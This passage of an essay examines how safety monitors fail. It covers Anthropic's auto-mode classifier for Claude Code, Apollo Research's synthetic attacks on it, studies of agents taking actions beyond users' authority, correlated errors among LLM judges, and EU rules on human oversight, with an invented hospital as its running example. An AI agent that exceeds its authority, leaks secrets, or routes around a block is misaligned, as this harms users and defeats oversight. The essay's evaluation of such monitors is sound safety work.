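Most importantly, the testers faced a stream of small requests with one danger hidden among them. A pharmacist who has the prescription, the kidney test and two minutes for each draft is doing a different job. Anthropic also makes this distinction. It wrote in its March article that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study is a strong argument against frequent approval requests, but it doesn't support removing a careful reviewer who sees a few well-prepared cases.

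### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each one contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages describe only flagged sessions. If, say, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate overall, despite its lower rate among flagged sessions.

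Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, found a block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is effective, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one block.

Attacks designed by outsiders are a tougher test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of these attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

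### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 software-operations tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or the risk unclear. In this test, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the workload and do not regard the two figures as contradictory. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and were ones where people had noticed something wrong. The 128 tasks concentrate on the kind of judgement that is hardest for the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's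 intent was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues also scored the whole permission system, not just the classifier, and they published in April, before Anthropic strengthened it.

Both figures can be right because a miss rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a classifier misses 81% of dangerous actions when the instructions are ambiguous and 11% when they are clear. If one dangerous action in ten follows from ambiguous instructions, the classifier misses 18% overall. If half do, it misses 46%. A classifier could therefore have a much higher miss rate at a company whose staff give their agents short, vague instructions than it has among Anthropic's employees.

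For the same reason, the hospital should measure an AI reviewer separately on routine repeats, new doses and incomplete records.

### What an AI reviewer needs to see

Like a pharmacist, an AI reviewer can also fail because it lacks relevant information. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a routine-looking command had a harmful effect that its wording did not reveal. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so a reviewer that reads only the text cannot tell the two apart.

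They then gave the same reviewing model different amounts of evidence. In one version, software first ran the command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the model a short report of the changes.

| What the AI reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
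| Also a report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that reviewers who work from text fail because they see too little, rather than because they are too lenient. The predictions support this. The model prevented even more harm with them than with the report, but it still blocked most of the harmless commands, presumably because it was uncertain about all of them.

The reviewer also has to be separate from the agent. In another system, the agent saw the same kind of changes after its command had run and had to undo any harm itself. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. Some harm, such as a leaked password, can't be undone.

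The hospital can apply only part of this. It can give an AI reviewer the same prescription, test results and list of medicines that the pharmacists see, but it has no isolated copy of the patient to try the message on first.

### Letting the AI settle clear cases

In a layered design, an AI reviewer settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a small version of this design, which an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person in a chat channel.

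Auto mode has fewer layers than this. A blocked action goes back to the agent, which may find another way or ask the user, and manual approval returns only after repeated blocks. Some customers have added their own human checks. One engineer at Gusto returns to checking each step when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so these accounts are weak evidence of how well the arrangement works. But they suggest that experienced users still want a person involved when mistakes are hard to undo or affect somebody else.

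People can also help when the classifier detects a danger but can't determine whether the user consented, because the user can answer that in seconds. "Did you mean to delete the shared copy as well?" is much easier to answer than whether an unfamiliar command is safe. The difficulty is asking such questions rarely enough that people still read them. Anthropic tried to correct the classifier's judgement of consent by changing its instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

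Jung and colleagues offer a way to decide which cases are clear enough. Their models compare two answers and say which is better. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a chance δ that the guarantee fails. The method then finds a confidence threshold λ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(the model agrees with people, given that its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

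It finds λ with a calibration set, a few hundred cases that people have already judged:

1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and look only at the cases above it.
2. Count how often the model disagrees with the people's majority verdict on those cases.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound for the true rate of disagreement.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Otherwise stop, and keep the last threshold that passed.

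Suppose the hospital sets both α and δ at 10% and has 500 calibration cases. At one threshold, 300 cases qualify and the model disagrees with the pharmacists on 18 of them, or 6%. The upper bound is about 8%, which is below α, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 400 cases qualify and the model disagrees on 36, or 9%. The upper bound is about 11%, which is above α, so the hospital keeps the higher threshold.

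A poor confidence score leaves few cases above the threshold. Jung and colleagues found that the usual scores were much too high, so they showed the model examples of how several people had judged earlier cases, had it predict each person's verdict on the new one, and averaged the predictions. Confidence was low when the predicted verdicts differed. This method roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error.

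They also arranged the models in a cascade. A small, cheap model judges first, and a stronger one receives only the cases where the first model's confidence is too low. In a test on summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement. When GPT-4 judged every case, it never reached the target in 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade reached it in 90.8% of the splits, in line with the method's guarantee of 90%, but it judged only 55.7% of cases. An organisation that wanted verdicts on the other 44% would need people to judge them. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 80%, the cascade judged 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper models handled most of these.

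The models in those experiments are old now, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the model. Like conformal prediction, it requires new cases to be of the same kind as the calibration cases.

### Agreement with people is not correctness

The guarantee concerns agreement, which can look impressive when nearly everything passes. Jarmak's figures fit the hospital well. Suppose a pharmacist and an AI reviewer judge the same 100 drafts. Both pass 85, both reject five, and each rejects five that the other passes, so they agree on 90%.

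Each of them passes 90% of drafts, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieve:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. The more alarming result is that the AI reviewer passed five of the ten drafts that the pharmacist rejected. A high agreement rate can hide such misses, because two reviewers who passed every draft would agree 100% of the time without catching any errors.

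If pharmacists consistently miss a type of error, a model that agrees with them will miss it too. The hospital should therefore calibrate an AI reviewer on drafts whose faults are known for certain, including planted ones, and set limits on both the faulty drafts the reviewer releases and its disagreements with pharmacists.

### When models make the same mistakes

An organisation might have several AI reviewers vote to catch errors that one would miss, but each added reviewer helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

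Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and for more accurate models. The link with accuracy may come partly from the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to the right one and good models tend to choose them. Either way, the most capable models, which an organisation would naturally prefer as reviewers, are also the most likely to share mistakes.

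Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. Among ten models acting as judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, and the ten together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated judges gives the same answer:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

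Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when a calculation that accounted for them found no significant difference. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes before relying on a vote.

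Choosing a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and cheaper, specialised judging models apply written marking criteria. Both types made errors in the same places, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. A cascade, in which a specialised model passes the cases it is unsure about to a language model, brought only small gains. The study tested two specialised models, and some apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human markers. Still, it shows a weakness in cascades, because the first model's confident errors never reach the second, which in this study would usually have made them too.

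For the hospital, shared mistakes could cancel the benefit of an AI reviewer. In an example with invented numbers, the AI reviewer reads all 1,000 drafts, blocks the clear errors, and passes 240 doubtful drafts to pharmacists. The pharmacists catch 80% of the faults they see and introduce errors into about 3% of the sound drafts.

| | Few shared mistakes | Many shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts the AI reviewer blocks | 20 | 15 |
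| Faulty drafts it passes to pharmacists | 22 | 10 |
| Faulty drafts it releases | 8 | 25 |
| Faulty messages that reach patients | About 19 | About 34 |

The simple automatic check in the earlier example left 32 faulty messages, so an AI reviewer that shares the drafting model's blind spots could do slightly worse than that check, even though it reads every draft. Buying the reviewer from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but the hospital would learn more by planting errors that the drafting model is known to make and counting how many the reviewer misses. The hospital's existing rule for mismatched doses would also help, because comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model.

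### Consistency and accountability

A classifier does not tire, and Anthropic's data show no decline over a session. But a language model can give different verdicts on the same case in different runs. A flaw in a shared AI reviewer also affects every draft in every hospital that uses it, whereas a pharmacist who misunderstands a guideline affects only the drafts in her own queue. A correction reaches all those hospitals just as quickly, but only if somebody has noticed the flaw.

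An AI reviewer can't be held accountable for its decisions in the way a pharmacist can. She can explain why she released a message, apologise to the patient and lose her licence. The Gusto engineer who checks his most sensitive work by hand told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That makes a user in auto mode responsible for actions she never saw, which a classifier approved under rules she may never have read.

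That seems fair only if she has real control over the arrangement. Jarmak argues for assigning responsibility only where control exists, and distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. If the messaging system sent messages regardless of an AI reviewer's warnings, the review would be advisory, however good the AI's judgement.

Whoever selects an AI reviewer's model, writes its rules and sets its thresholds has most of the control over it. In the hospital, that should be the chief pharmacist, not the ward pharmacist on duty when a wrong message goes out. To carry the responsibility, she would need regular audits of the messages the AI reviewer released, notice of every change to the model, the power to send all drafts back to people, and enough pharmacists to read them.

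## What does the law require of a human in the loop?

The law partly determines what a reviewer must be able to do and who is responsible for a wrong message, so the chief pharmacist can't decide these things alone. In the European Union, two laws matter most. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement.

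Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, border control and access to essential services. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess. The invented hospital's message system would meet the second condition if it counted as a medical device that requires such an assessment. The example leaves this open, so we will assume that it does.

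Having a pharmacist review the messages wouldn't take the system out of the high-risk class. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). This is because a person's involvement can't change the system's intended purpose, according to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A company also can't avoid the class by splitting the work between several systems, because the guidelines treat them as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

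### Article 14 and the escalation policy

Article 14 of the Act applies first to the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A hospital that bought the system would be a deployer, but it could take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on the product.

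The system must enable its overseers to do five things. The hospital can provide for each one in its escalation policy or build it into an intervention point.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Field or property | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Reviewer's role; information shown | Pharmacists know the measured error rate for each kind of message |
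| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Order in which information appears | For risky drafts, the pharmacist enters the dose she expects before she sees the system's |
| Interpret the output correctly | Information shown | The screen shows which rule held the draft and what its confidence score means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Permitted decisions; place in the process | She can edit or block a draft before the patient sees it |
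| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Power to halt; default | The chief pharmacist can stop all messages, and patients then receive a fixed text with a phone number |

The first duty calls for more than a notice that AI can make mistakes. In the hospital, 25% of messages about a new dose of a high-risk drug are wrong, compared with 2.5% of messages about repeat prescriptions. A pharmacist who knows this can check the new-dose messages more carefully.

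The duty on over-reliance is the weakest of the five, because it requires only that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias. A provider might claim to comply by displaying a warning, although research on automation has found that training and instructions do little to prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which it is used. It also discusses how hard the duty is to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning appears, but not whether a pharmacist is aware of the bias as she reviews a case. The share of planted errors she catches would be better evidence than the warning.

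Whether a reviewer interprets the scores correctly depends partly on how well the scores are calibrated. If the scores are too high, even a pharmacist who fully understands what they are supposed to mean will trust them too much.

For the fourth duty, the timing of the review matters as much as the controls the reviewer has. A pharmacist can't reverse a dose that a patient has already taken, so she must be able to override the system before the message goes out. The wording may also allow a very limited power, since a pharmacist who could only release or block drafts could still disregard the system's output. Chiodo and colleagues interpret "effective" oversight as requiring more than that, but object that the law doesn't define what would be enough.

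Switching the system off doesn't always leave it in a safe state, because patients still need instructions. The table therefore includes a fixed text.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, no catch rate, and no share of outputs that a person must review. Its safeguards must be proportionate to the risk, so a supervisor on the loop may be enough for some systems. Staffing is mainly the deployer's responsibility. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) requires the deployer to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

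### Two people for every match

The Act is much more precise about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a list. Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer may act on it.

An inspector could check the human involvement this rule requires, because it specifies the number of reviewers, their qualifications, what they have to do, and the default. The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer who copies the first adds no protection, and the nurses' double-checks in hospitals rarely turned out to be independent. Requiring two reviewers also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, two independent reviewers will together reject almost 10%.

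The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can do great harm.

### When the duties start

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

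| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Those with a use listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Those that are regulated products or their safety components, which here includes the hospital's |
| 2 August 2030 | Those intended for public authorities that were already on the market when the duties began |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), one lawfully marketed unit lets the provider keep selling the same type and model. A private hospital could therefore introduce its system in July 2028, give its reviewers no real power, and stay outside Article 14 as long as the design remained the same. A hospital that regularly replaces its model probably couldn't rely on this exemption.

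Delays in preparing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only once standards and other compliance tools were available, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. If the standards are late again, organisations will have to comply without them.

Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) concern which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. They will not be binding. The Omnibus provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, and on deployers' duties under Article 26. By early October 2026, the Commission appeared to have published neither these nor the final classification guidelines. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, does have a guideline on Article 14,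 the *Human oversight guideline*, which refers to the Act's text of June 2024.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of an online credit application. It covers only decisions that involve personal data. Where such decisions are allowed, organisations must protect people's rights, for instance by letting them ask for a person to intervene.

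The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 made it harder for an organisation to avoid the prohibition by having an employee sign each decision. The court treated a credit agency's score as the automated decision where lenders rely heavily on it.

This affects designs that are AI-in-the-loop only in name. Suppose a lender buys credit scores from an agency, calls them advice, and has loan officers make the decisions. If the officers refuse everyone who scores below 600, the law can treat the score as the decision, even if an officer signs the refusal letter. The agency can then be responsible too, although it never meets the applicant.

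To show that its officers really decide, the lender would need evidence that they use information other than the score. It could plant two test applications, one with a good score from someone who has just lost his job, and one with a bad score caused by a debt the applicant has since repaid. If officers follow the score in both cases, the lender has no such evidence.

Chiodo and colleagues also cite EU guidelines that call for "meaningful" oversight. The guidelines they cite date from February 2018, almost six years before the ruling, though they present them as following from it. Lenders therefore had plenty of warning before the ruling that a reviewer's signature might not be enough.

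Real human involvement can take a decision outside the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. If a lender's officers make genuine decisions using a high-risk scoring system, that system must still meet Article 14 of the AI Act.

### Responsibility and explainability

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require more. They argue that the reviewer should at least be able to shape the final output, and ideally exchange questions and answers with the system as it works. For example, a credit system could ask a loan officer whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what to use in place of a missing credit history.

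But more interaction makes it harder to tell afterwards who caused a bad result. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability, but they use "explainability" in two senses. One is how well the reviewer understands the system while she works, which should improve with more interaction. The other is how well an investigator can explain the outcome afterwards, which gets worse.

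Investigating a case is difficult because ten yes-or-no questions allow up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) paths, and a complete log would show only the path the case took. If the pharmacist had answered the third question differently, the system might have asked different questions from then on, and nobody knows how she would have answered those.

Still, a purely theoretical argument may not justify the word "unavoidable". The system could record how each answer changed the draft. After an error, the hospital could rerun the case with one answer changed and have another pharmacist continue from there. This wouldn't settle every case, but it could show that a particular answer made no difference.

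The trade-off also assumes that the reviewer has time to use her influence. Suppose the hospital gives a pharmacist 30 seconds per draft so that she can review 960 in eight hours. If she acts only at the end and releases a wrong dose, the log clearly shows that she released it. The hospital could then easily hold her responsible, but this could be unfair, because 30 seconds might be enough to compare the dose with the prescription but too little to look for a missing kidney test.

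If the system instead asks her ten questions about each draft, she has three seconds to answer each one. She would probably accept whatever answers it suggested, so the questions would give her hardly any more influence. The log would still contain ten occasions on which she seemed to exercise judgement, which would add to the evidence against her.

### Blame without power

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Chiodo and colleagues cite Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. They report that the employee at the wheel in the fatal Uber crash faced all the criminal liability, even though the company had failed to act on safety flaws in its technology.

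They also describe a case without AI, the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019. The alarm didn't tell the employee on duty exactly where the fire was. He was on his third day and had no supervisor with him. He had to send a guard to check the attic, a six-minute climb, and the guard went up into the neighbouring building by mistake. The employee then rang his manager, who didn't answer at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the alarm and the call to the fire brigade. An investigator could find human error at several of these steps, but an alarm that gave a precise location, better training and clear permission to call the fire brigade would probably have helped more than a more careful employee.

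The AI Act might not protect the pharmacist who reviews each draft in 30 seconds from similar blame. On paper, she can understand the system, override any draft and ask for a halt. She could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, or that the hospital failed in its duty to support her, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

Chiodo and colleagues oppose making a reviewer solely liable unless she acted maliciously or with serious negligence. As a possible model for dividing liability, they point to British cases about workers who got cancer after asbestos exposure at several workplaces. Nobody could establish which employer had caused the disease. In a 2006 case, the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure at its workplace. Chiodo and colleagues knew of no EU or UK court that had yet ruled on the failure of a human-in-the-loop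 system.

The same reasoning could apply to the hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pharmacists catch 80% of faulty drafts with two minutes for each and 40% with 30 seconds. If they read all 1,000 drafts at the faster pace, they miss 30 of the day's 50 errors instead of 10. Nobody can tell which of the 30 they would have caught with more time, just as nobody could tell which employer's asbestos caused the cancer. But about 20 of the 30, or two-thirds, were missed because of a time limit the pharmacists didn't set. A court that followed the asbestos cases could assign at least that share to the hospital if someone had measured the catch rate at both speeds.
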